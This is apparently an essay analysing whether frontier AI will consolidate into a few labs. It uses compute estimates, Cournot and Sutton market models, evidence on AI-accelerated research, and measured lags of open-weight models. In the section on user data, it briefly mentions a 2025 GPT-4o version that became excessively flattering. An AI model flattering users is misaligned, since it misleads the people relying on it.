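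Anthropic put a larger share of its compute into research in 2026. Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of the year went on serving customers. When demand jumps, a lab in this position can move chips from research to serving customers, though this slows development.

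Compute that a cloud company uses to sell a lab's models is harder to classify. Anthropic pays for this compute, so Epoch AI counts it as roughly a tenth of Anthropic's total. OpenAI didn't pay for the compute Microsoft used to sell OpenAI's models, and Epoch AI probably leaves it out. Including it could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%, to nearly 2.2 million H100e, and widen its lead over Anthropic.

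### What the estimates leave out

The latest figures available for all five labs are from December 2025, and the industry's computing power has grown quickly since then. On 25 November 2026, Epoch AI listed its data on chip users as last updated on 9 September. Shipments of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone came to 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, more than OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025. The total compute of the chips that all the major vendors sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, as Juniewicz and You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026).

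Anthropic has probably gained on OpenAI since then. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026). Anthropic spent $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 80% of what OpenAI would spend in an average quarter under its $50 billion plan for the year. But $5 billion of Anthropic's spending was for short-term capacity, which costs considerably more than the same compute under a multi-year contract, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). Anthropic's supply of chips has therefore grown more slowly than its spending.

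It has become harder to tell how much computing power SpaceXAI itself uses. SpaceX's Memphis sites had grown to about 1.4 million H100e by mid-2026, but Anthropic was renting about 280,000 of that, possibly more, and Google was due to start using a similar amount in October.

H100e totals can also miss gains in running AI agents, whose speed depends partly on things such as memory. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute grew 2.6-fold. A lab with newer chips may therefore serve many more customers than its H100e total suggests. The estimates don't show how often chips sit idle, either.

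The count of users excludes Chinese labs because Epoch AI has so far covered only American developers. In the ownership data, all Chinese companies together own just over 5% of compute sold, or about a million H100e, which is less than Anthropic was using. That figure excludes smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. It also isn't broken down by company, so it doesn't show how much compute DeepSeek, Alibaba or any other Chinese lab has.

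## Testing whether rising costs leave room for only three labs

None of the five leading American labs had a decisive lead in compute at the end of 2025, but the cost of keeping up could still force some out. How many labs survive depends on how that cost compares with their sales, and on whether they compete mainly on price or on quality.

### The natural monopoly argument

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several could. Water supply is the usual example, because a second network of pipes would add a great deal of cost and no water. In formal terms, costs have to be subadditive. Let C(q) be one firm's cost of producing q units. A market that buys Q units is a natural monopoly if

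C(Q) < C(q₁) + C(q₂) + … + C(qₖ)

for every way of dividing Q among two or more firms.

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) applied this reasoning to AI models, which are expensive to train and cheap to run. Suppose a lab spends F a year on developing its model and c on answering each query. A single lab answering all Q queries would spend F + cQ, while k labs sharing them would spend kF + cQ in total. The extra (k − 1)F pays for developing the same abilities again. Vipra and Korinek thought a single producer would in principle be most efficient but would have a lot of market power. They expected one or a few labs at the frontier, with intense competition among less capable models. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman made a related case in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which also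 covers chips and cloud computing.

The inequality holds even if queries are expensive, provided that each one costs the same. But a merger would save less if labs spend a larger share of their money answering queries. Suppose three labs each spend $100 billion on compute and, like OpenAI in 2025, divide it evenly between development and inference. A single lab answering all the queries would spend $50 billion on development and $150 billion on inference, reducing the total from $300 billion to $200 billion. This $100 billion saving overstates the waste if the three models are good at different things, or if one lab finds a method that the others missed.

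Subadditive costs also don't guarantee that only one firm will survive. Several labs can stay in business in a natural monopoly if prices are high enough to cover each one's development costs. To work out how many, we need a model of how they compete.

### How many labs can cover their fixed costs

The French mathematician Augustin Cournot published the standard model in 1838. Each firm decides how much to sell, given what the others are selling, and the price settles where buyers will take the total. Suppose the price falls in a straight line as total sales rise, so that P = a − bQ. A lab selling q queries then earns (P − c)q before fixed costs. Once n identical labs have all chosen their most profitable quantity, each sells (a − c) ÷ (b(n + 1)) queries, and the price exceeds the cost of a query by (a − c) ÷ (n + 1). Multiplying the two gives

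profit per lab before fixed costs = V ÷ (n + 1)², where V = (a − c)² ÷ b

V measures the size of the market, and a monopolist would earn a quarter of it. A lab stays only if its profit covers the fixed cost F, so the number of survivors is the largest whole number n for which

n ≤ √(V ÷ F) − 1

For example, if V is $1,600 billion a year and F is $100 billion, V divided by F is 16. The square root of 16 is 4, which leaves room for three labs. In the table, the buyers' gain is what the queries are worth to buyers minus what they pay. All amounts are in billions of dollars a year.

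| Labs | Profit per lab before F | Profit per lab after F | Buyers' gain | Total gain, buyers and labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| 2 | 178 | 78 | 356 | 511 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 450 | 450 |
| 4 | 64 | −36 | 512 | 368 |

Three labs produce a smaller total gain than one because they spend an extra $200 billion on development. Buyers still gain more than twice as much from three labs as from a monopolist, so a regulator who cares mainly about buyers would not want them to merge.

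The number of labs that survive depends heavily on F. With the same V, four labs survive if F is $50 billion. Only one survives if F is $200 billion, because two labs would earn $178 billion each. Exactly three survive only if F is more than $64 billion and no more than $100 billion. Only the ratio of V to F matters, so doubling both doesn't change the result. These amounts are far larger than today's. Anthropic's research and training compute cost about $6 billion in the first half of 2026.

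Rising development costs reduce the number of labs that a market of a given size can support, while market growth increases it. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra couldn't tell which effect would be larger. If V started at $1,600 billion and doubled every year, while F started at $50 billion and tripled every year, the market would have room for four labs at first, three a year later, and two the year after that.

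By Anthropic's own figures, its revenue has grown faster than its compute spending. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that revenue grew about tenfold a year from 2023 to 2025 (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). Compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year. But Anthropic took some of its revenue from OpenAI, so the whole market grew more slowly than Anthropic did.

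Forecasts based on cost alone have held up poorly for the same reason. The blogger tmychow estimated in *The Intelligence Consolidation* that a frontier training run in 2028 would cost about $19 billion and need a data centre costing $152 billion to $304 billion. Even $152 billion would have taken all of Microsoft's cash and a year of its free cash flow. By mid-2026 Anthropic alone had signed leases worth more than $304 billion, though it still has to earn the money to pay for them.

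The Cournot model also assumes that labs choose quantities. If identical labs competed only on price, each would undercut the others until the price fell to c. No lab could then recover F, and at most one would survive. Economists call this Bertrand competition. Korinek and Vipra thought in 2024 that the market was close to it, with prices barely covering the cost of running the models. That no longer describes Anthropic, whose revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about twice its compute bill, including research.

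Economic theory offers a reason to prefer the Cournot model here. David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in 1983 that firms that build capacity first and then compete on price can end up at the Cournot outcome. Labs do something similar when they commit to chips months or years ahead. The result depends on scarce capacity, so a glut of chips would push the market back towards a price war.

### Why a bigger market may not add labs

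F is a fixed number in the Cournot model, but labs choose how much to spend on development. The economist John Sutton studied this kind of spending, called endogenous sunk costs, in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). A firm chooses these costs, cannot recover them, and uses them to raise what buyers will pay, as with advertising or research. Sutton compared 20 food and drink industries in six countries. Large markets could support many firms in industries with little advertising, such as salt and sugar. Heavily advertised industries, such as soft drinks, stayed concentrated even in large markets because firms responded to a bigger market by spending more on their brands.

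A simple version of Sutton's model shows how this works. Buyers spend a total of S and choose the product that offers the most quality for its price. If N labs have equally good models, each earns S ÷ N² before development costs. Suppose that raising quality by 1% takes β% more development spending. If every lab chooses its most profitable level of quality, N labs can all cover their costs only if

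β ≥ 2(N − 1)² ÷ N

The result does not depend on the size of the market, S. Doubling S doubles what a lab gains from a slightly better model, so all the labs spend twice as much on quality and there is still no room for another lab. This is how V and F could double together.

The number of labs that can survive depends on how hard it is to improve a model, which is measured by β. Two labs can survive if β is at least 1, three if it is at least 2.7, and four if it is at least 4.5. If doubling quality takes ten times the spending, β is about 3.3 and three labs survive. If it takes five times the spending, β is 2.3 and two survive, while at thirty times, β is 4.9 and four survive. Fewer labs survive when improvement is cheaper because each has more to gain by outspending the others.

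β would be hard to measure because quality here means what buyers will pay for, which benchmark scores don't capture. tmychow's essay suggests that intelligence may rise by only a fixed amount each time compute multiplies, but that each such gain could multiply the economic return. In that case β stays roughly constant and the contest never ends. If buyers instead decide that existing models are good enough, each improvement earns less, β rises, and more labs can survive.

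The model also assumes that all buyers want the same kind of quality. In *Technology and Market Structure* (1998), Sutton showed that an industry can spend heavily on research and remain fragmented if buyers want different products and research on one doesn't improve the others. AI models mostly look like the opposite. As Korinek and Vipra point out, the same AI model can plan a holiday and check computer code, so general improvements win customers in many fields at once.

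Usage data in tmychow's essay partly supports both sides. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many labs' models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet led in programming while a Google model led in translation and legal work. But models stayed in the top five for an average of just over six weeks, and half stayed for three weeks or less. Because customers switch so readily, labs have a strong reason to keep spending.

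### Amodei's case for "three, maybe four"

Amodei told Patel that he expected AI to have "three, maybe four" players, like cloud computing. The lab he runs would be one of them, and he had given investors a forecast of profits from 2028, so he has an interest in the prediction. His reasoning is still worth testing because he mentioned Cournot and his argument is close to Cournot's.

Amodei attributes monopolies such as Facebook's to network effects, where each new user makes a service more valuable to the others. He sees little of that in AI models, and argues that the number of firms stays small because entry takes so much money and expertise. Someone with $100 billion to invest would still have to match skills that the existing firms have spent years building, and succeeding would reduce the profits that made the market attractive. Amodei also expects labs to have more pricing power than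 cloud companies, because models differ from one another more than cloud services do.

He gave a stylised example of how a lab could make money. The lab buys $100 billion of compute a year, using half to serve customers and half to train new models. Customers pay it $150 billion, leaving a profit of $50 billion. Labs were losing money at the time, he said, because training costs were growing so fast. A model that cost $1 billion to train might bring in $4 billion the next year and cost $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion over its life. But if the lab also spent $10 billion that year training the next model, it would lose $7 billion for the year.

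The first example fits the Cournot model surprisingly well. The lab earns $100 billion before paying $50 billion in development costs. If three such labs shared the market, V would be $100 billion × 4², or $1,600 billion. With four labs, each would earn $64 billion before development costs and $14 billion after them. With five, each would earn $44 billion before development costs and lose money. Amodei's numbers therefore imply four labs. But his example counts only compute, and staff and other costs could easily exceed the remaining $14 billion, leaving room for only three.

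Patel was not persuaded. He pointed out that the industry already had three leading firms and none was profitable. He argued that training the next model is part of the business, because a lab that stopped would keep its margins for only a couple of months. Labs can charge high prices only while their models are better than the alternatives, so they would have to keep improving indefinitely. He also questioned why a lab should devote only half of its compute to research if more research would produce faster progress.

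Amodei answered that spending more on research brings diminishing returns. Raising the research share from 50% to 70% costs $20 billion a year and increases training compute by a factor of only 1.4, which might not improve the model much. He also expected training budgets to level off eventually, since compute cannot keep tripling every year in an economy that grows far more slowly.

Sutton's model supports Patel on this point. A profit of $50 billion per lab gives each a reason to spend more on quality, which the others then have to match. Amodei's reply holds only if buyers care little about small improvements, but in Menlo Ventures' surveys, OpenAI lost nearly half its share of business spending in two years as rivals' models improved. If the labs keep raising their spending, three could remain without making much profit.

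Patel's last objection was that AI research depends heavily on intelligence, which will be abundant if the labs succeed, and that algorithmic advances already spread unusually fast. Cheap imitation would also help spread them. Amodei accepted that AI that can build AI could spread the ability to make models throughout the economy, but he thought this was far in the future and would remove companies' advantages in every other industry too.

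### Whether AI-accelerated research widens a lead

AI that speeds up AI research could also have the opposite effect and concentrate the market. Korinek and Vipra described in 2024 how a lab with better internal models makes faster progress on the next ones and so extends its lead, as long as further progress doesn't become harder too quickly.

Sutton's model gives an idea of what such a lead would be worth. A lab's profit before development costs is

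S × (1 − (N − 1) ÷ R)²

To find R, divide the lab's quality by each lab's quality, including its own, and add up the results. With three equal labs, R is 3 and each lab makes a profit equal to 11% of buyers' spending. If one lab becomes twice as good as the other two, its R is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 and its profit rises to 36%. Each rival's R is 1 + 1 + ½ = 2.5, and its profit falls to 4%. The rivals would then struggle to pay for the research they needed to catch up.

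But if AI makes research cheaper for every lab by the same proportion, β and the number of surviving labs stay the same. Those labs build better models for the same money. Concentration depends on whether AI helps the leader more than its rivals.

The best evidence that AI is speeding up research comes from Anthropic. Staff from METR, an outside evaluation group, spent eleven weeks at the company, where they reviewed internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

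The estimate is based partly on Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. The analysis may have understated Anthropic's earlier performance, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other labs do.

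METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If so, at least part of Anthropic's advantage is knowledge that rivals could use.

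Unreleased models make any lead harder to see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. That pattern no longer fits once its internal models are included. A lab's position on a public leaderboard may therefore understate how far ahead its researchers' own tools are.

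Compute limits how far better AI researchers can carry a lab. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used a simple model to work out how much AI must be helping Anthropic's staff. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) In the model, researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally:

rate of discovery ∝ √(researchers' work × compute for experiments)

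A lab would need four to nine times as much work from its researchers to double or triple its rate of progress with the same compute. Cotra put the current figure at perhaps tenfold, because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelvefold. By the same formula, a rival with a quarter of the research work could compensate with four times the compute for experiments. That favours Google, which could give DeepMind more of its chips.

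OpenAI is also using AI for much of its research. In October 2026, its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to customers. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. A lab pays only what it costs to run its own models, while a newcomer that rents them has to pay list price.

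Google DeepMind gave a different account in October, reporting no significant speed-up in its AI progress even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab attributed the unusual strength of its Gemini 4 model to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. The two statements may describe different periods, or Kavukcuoglu may have used a looser standard than the October report.

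These accounts don't show that the feedback favours one lab. METR examined only Anthropic, and OpenAI's task success rates can't be converted into a rate of progress. If AI doubled every lab's speed, a follower's six-month lag would shrink to three months, but if it doubled only the leader's speed, two labs that started level would be a year of ordinary progress apart after twelve months.

To show that one lab was pulling away, METR or another outside group would have to test several labs' models in the same way, including unreleased ones. The leader's margin would need to grow over several generations of models on an unchanged benchmark, by more than its extra compute could explain. Public scores show no such growth so far. Anthropic led OpenAI by one point on the Intelligence Index in both July and October 2026.

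### Other industries with high fixed costs

Amodei's comparison with cloud computing is fair in terms of the number of firms. Three companies hold roughly two-thirds of the world's cloud capacity, according to the Brookings figure. If they were equal in size, they would add about 1,480 to the HHI, compared with 2,770 for the three leading labs in Menlo's survey of business spending on language models. Cloud computing is therefore less concentrated, and Oracle and CoreWeave have both managed to compete in it. A cloud company that loses customers can also rent its data centres to someone else, as SpaceX has done in Memphis, whereas a lab can't recover the money it spent on a model that nobody wants.

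Memory chips are another example. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM, the working memory in computers. Their chips are close substitutes, and several competitors left after price slumps. China's CXMT has since entered with state support, so even very high costs don't keep out a company whose backers have reasons other than profit.

Contract chip-making shows that an industry that has narrowed to three leading firms can keep narrowing to one. According to tmychow, 26 manufacturers could make chips at the 130-nanometre generation in the early 2000s, but only three could make the 7-nanometre generation in 2020. TSMC is now alone at the frontier, tmychow says, with about 67% of the world market. That share alone contributes about 4,490 points to the market's HHI. An advanced factory costs about a thousand times as much as one did in the early 1970s, and at each generation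 of chips, firms that couldn't pay for the next one dropped out.

High-speed trading, by contrast, still supports many firms. Three main groups run the microwave networks that carry prices between the Chicago and New Jersey exchanges, and many trading firms share them. The profit from being fastest is limited, so tmychow argues that rivals have little reason to keep outspending one another. In Sutton's terms, spending more on quality stopped being profitable while many firms were still competing.

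High fixed costs therefore don't imply that an industry will have three leading firms in particular. Two companies, Airbus and Boeing, make nearly all large passenger jets. Some industries do have three leaders, but those examples can be cherry-picked. Leading firms in AI also seem easier to displace than those in chip-making. AMD, Intel's long-time rival in computer processors, had about a quarter of that market in the mid-2000s, then lost most of its share and recovered only after Intel had stagnated for a decade. Google rose from seventh to third on the Intelligence Index in less than two months in the autumn of 2026, although winning back customers may take longer.

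## Testing whether followers and open models keep the market open

The cost models so far include only labs that pay to stay at the frontier. A lab that stays some months behind spends less, and if its models satisfy most buyers, the leaders can't charge much for anything those models can also do. The philosopher Goldstein and the law professor Salib (2026) base their case in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* on such followers. They also argue that user data is no longer much of a barrier to entry, and that a little market power may be good for innovation.

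### What it costs to be six months behind

Goldstein and Salib compare the cost of training with the size of the market. GPT-4 cost OpenAI about $100 million to train and GPT-5 perhaps $1 billion, while OpenAI's expected revenue for 2025 was more than $13 billion. On those figures, many labs could afford to compete, but the final training run is only a small part of development costs. OpenAI's total research and development budget for 2025 was $19 billion.

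The argument therefore depends on followers avoiding most of that research. Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek's V3, which beat GPT-4 and cost just over $5 million to train. Critics objected that this figure leaves out DeepSeek's research costs. Goldstein and Salib reply that the GPT-4 figure leaves out OpenAI's research costs too, and that anyone can now train a model as good as V3 for about $5 million. That is a good answer for V3, because DeepSeek published its methods, but the leading labs mostly don't publish theirs. Much of the saving also came from waiting, since V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4.

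A follower that lags by six months saves less. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. At that rate, the cost would fall by about 40% in six months. Epoch AI more recently estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, or about 60% in six months.

They add that capability rises slowly with compute, following a power law. The best-known version comes from Jared Kaplan and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020):

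loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. A lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would have a loss only about 12% higher (10^0.05 ≈ 1.12). Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. This favours followers, although a small difference in loss can still determine whether an agent finishes a long job.

The two effects can be combined in a rough formula. Suppose the leader's training compute grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's compute spending has, and better methods reduce the compute needed sixfold a year. A follower that knows those methods and wants to match the leader's model of m months ago needs

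follower's compute ÷ leader's compute = 24^(−m ÷ 12)

A lab six months behind the leader needs about a fifth of the leader's compute, and a lab a year behind needs a twenty-fourth. If research costs scaled the same way, a lab six months behind Anthropic would have needed about $1.2 billion of research and training compute in the first half of 2026. That is far less than Anthropic's $6 billion but still too much for most start-ups.

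In Sutton's model, more labs can survive when performance rises slowly with compute. Goldstein and Salib say doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more compute. If it takes a thousand times the spending, β is about 10 and six labs can survive. But this assumes buyers will pay only twice as much for twice the performance. If they will pay much more, β is lower and fewer labs survive.

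### Whether user data protects the leaders

Some scholars expect AI to concentrate as social media did, because more users provide more data, which improves the model and attracts still more users. Goldstein and Salib answer that labs now improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever reasoning led to correct answers. Good problems and virtual environments to practise in are the scarce input, and engineers can build them without users. Too much training on users' preferences can make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of GPT-4o became excessively flattering.

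Data that Anthropic released in December 2026 supports the view that reinforcement learning is important. Three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same loss after their initial training on text but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3.

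User data could become valuable again for work that is hard to simulate. Goldstein and Salib's example is an electrician's job, which a model might have to learn by watching video and directing a person. Coding agents may already benefit from user data to a lesser degree, since their customers accept or reject thousands of pieces of real work a day. The network effect looks weak, but a lab with more paying customers also has more money to build practice environments, which are expensive.

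### Catching up with a tenth of the compute

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether labs with so much less compute can compensate by inventing better algorithms, copying the leaders' methods or training on the leaders' models. Each approach makes up for the gap only to the extent that it helps the poorer lab more than the richer one.

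Poorer labs probably can't keep the market open by inventing better algorithms. A shortage of chips pushes labs to economise, and DeepSeek has produced several influential techniques. But testing ideas takes compute, and the richest labs can also pay more for researchers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Some algorithms also work better at larger scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one technique makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one four times as efficient. A poor lab that discovered this technique would gain less from it than its richer rivals.

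Copying can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and with limited public information. Its version scored 80% on a standard measure, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and probably used about half the compute. Several labs also released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. But leaders can copy followers too, especially when followers publish their models. A follower's new training run may also take another three months, during which the leader keeps improving. And copying hasn't saved MiniMax and Z.ai most of the cost of experiments.

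Training on a stronger model's outputs, often called distillation, helps followers most. The follower sends the leader's model many requests and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens, while DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to pass much of its R1 model's ability on to smaller models. R1 scored 80% on a hard school mathematics contest, and a model with 32 billion parameters trained on its outputs scored 73%, but the smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored only 29%.

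Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a lab reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute, which would narrow a tenfold compute gap but not close it. By the rough formula above, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would be nearly nine months behind. If distillation cut the compute it needed to a third, the lag would fall to about four and a half months.

Distillation also gives the leaders some control over how fast others follow, since the leaders can block suspicious accounts or sell their best models only to selected customers. A follower still has to do its own reinforcement learning, because copied answers are a poor substitute for a model's own trial and error.

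### Measured lags

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking the best open-weight model's score and finding when a closed model first reached it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several such measurements, including Barry's measurement of cybersecurity skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own security tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses an Artificial Analysis index built for comparing models over time.

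| Date | Source | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability | 3 months on average |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General ability | 3 months (best Chinese model), 6 months (best American model) |

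Part of the variation comes from the kind of task. AISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short security exercises but almost seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. Buyers pay the most for long tasks, so an average over short questions may understate the commercially important lag. However, AISI treats the longer test as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

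The measured lag also depends on the day it is measured. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The lag grows until the next release and then drops, so an average over several months is more reliable than any one day's figure.

A lag of a few months can also hide a large difference in ability. Epoch AI's average lag of four months corresponded to a gap of 8 points on its general index. Epoch AI also found that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. The two measures can differ because closed models improve in jumps. In cybersecurity, The Decoder reported, Lyptus Research found that open models lagged by 5.7 months and that the length of task the best models can handle had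 been doubling every 5.7 months. Open models could therefore handle tasks only about half as long as the best models could.

It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's range fell from 6–10 months for models released between January and September 2025 to 4–7 months, while Epoch AI's average rose from three months to four. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into early scaling, reasoning and agent periods, and finds that open models took half as long in each period as in the previous one to match the period's first closed model. But that closed model is no longer the best by the time open models match it, and three periods are too few to establish a trend.

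These figures compare only publicly available models, and the labs have better ones. Anthropic disclosed three unreleased models dating from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. A follower three months behind the best public model may therefore be further behind the best existing model, and it can't train on the outputs of a model that only its lab can use.

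### Algorithms can be shared or kept secret

Kaplan, who led the work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The largest may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, commenting under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), pointed out that the Fable models could have taken more.

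Many companies could afford a training run of that size if they knew what to run. An H100 running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, the run would cost $105 million to $210 million, which is at most about 3.5% of what Anthropic spent on research and training compute in the first half of 2026.

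Whether Kaplan's finding favours followers depends on how fast that knowledge spreads. When a lab publishes a method, or a researcher who knows it changes jobs, a follower benefits without paying for the failed experiments. When the lab keeps it secret, followers have to rediscover it, and spending the same amount on a training run won't produce the same model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic crediting the unusually large improvement in Claude Mythos Preview to human research whose details it would not publish. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that labs usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons and that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals.

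Secrets in AI have usually leaked within months, but learning to use a method well can take much longer. Epoch AI heard second-hand that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's first reasoning model about two weeks after its announcement. Yet the blog *nostalgebraist's Shortform* observes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, and Anthropic's only in late 2025. It suggests that Anthropic's acceleration came from the same kind of large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI's, whereas METR credits most of it to AI's help with research. If the blog is right, even a lab with plenty of compute and talent needed about a year to get the full benefit of a method it already knew.

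### Meta and SpaceX try again

Meta and SpaceX have gained on the leading labs in a different way, by spending money from their other businesses. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the closed models when it came out in 2024, by Raschka's measure, but Meta then fell back. It responded by hiring heavily, reportedly offering some researchers $100 million, and by moving towards closed models. By July 2026 Meta was back among the top six labs on the Intelligence Index, and SpaceXAI was fourth. Meta was briefly third in September. Epoch AI thinks SpaceXAI's earlier Grok 3 and Grok 4 models were probably inefficient for their size, which suggests the company made up for weaker methods with more compute.

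Companies like these can keep a market open even when they can't make a profit in it. In the Cournot example with room for three labs, a fourth would lose $36 billion a year, and so would each of the others. If advertising revenue let Meta absorb that loss for several years, labs without another source of money might have to leave first. In the meantime, buyers' annual gain would rise from $450 billion to $512 billion. *The Warring States Period* was right to treat this kind of outside funding as a form of competitive pressure.

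The two labs' return shows that a few very rich companies can re-enter if their shareholders remain patient, but it doesn't follow that a newcomer could do the same. Both labs already had a great deal of compute at the end of 2025, yet by late October 2026 neither was within seven points of Anthropic. Both parent companies also have other uses for their chips.

### Who keeps the profit

Critics of Goldstein and Salib can accept that followers are only months behind and still expect a few labs to take most of the profit, because buyers may pay far more for the best model. Suppose a leading model costs $8 per task and succeeds 90% of the time, while a follower's costs $1 and succeeds 80% of the time. If each failure costs the buyer $100 to fix, the leader's model costs an average of $18 per task (8 + 10% × 100) and the follower's costs $21, so the leader's is the better buy even at eight times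 the price. If a failure costs only $20, the follower's model is cheaper, at $5 per task against $10. The two models cost the same when a failure costs $70.

Open models are cheap enough to win the easier work. Using developers' advertised prices, AISI found that security tasks both models always solved cost $15.17 each with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. In a similar comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. Developers also use open models heavily. Cloutier and colleagues reported in August 2026 that Fireworks, a company known for running open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That was twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March, although the comparison leaves out ChatGPT and is several months out of date.

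Revenue is much more concentrated than use. China's six leading AI firms, which release many of the best open-weight models, earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue rose by nearly half between the second and third quarters of 2026, to about $17 billion, according to TMTPost. Cloutier and colleagues think that in those same months GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 became capable of many of the coding tasks Anthropic had made its money from. So far the evidence favors the critics, who expect cheap alternatives to have little effect. But one quarter isn't enough to show they're right, because large customers take time to test and switch models.

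Goldstein and Salib wouldn't necessarily object to the leaders' profits. They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who argued that the prospect of temporary monopoly profits gives firms a reason to innovate. On this view, innovation peaks at a moderate level of competition, where firms can still earn those profits but also face pressure from rivals. The evidence for this peak comes mainly from a 2005 study of British firms that Aghion and Howitt wrote with three colleagues. Goldstein and Salib think the AI market may be near the peak, with about four firms at the frontier and followers close behind.

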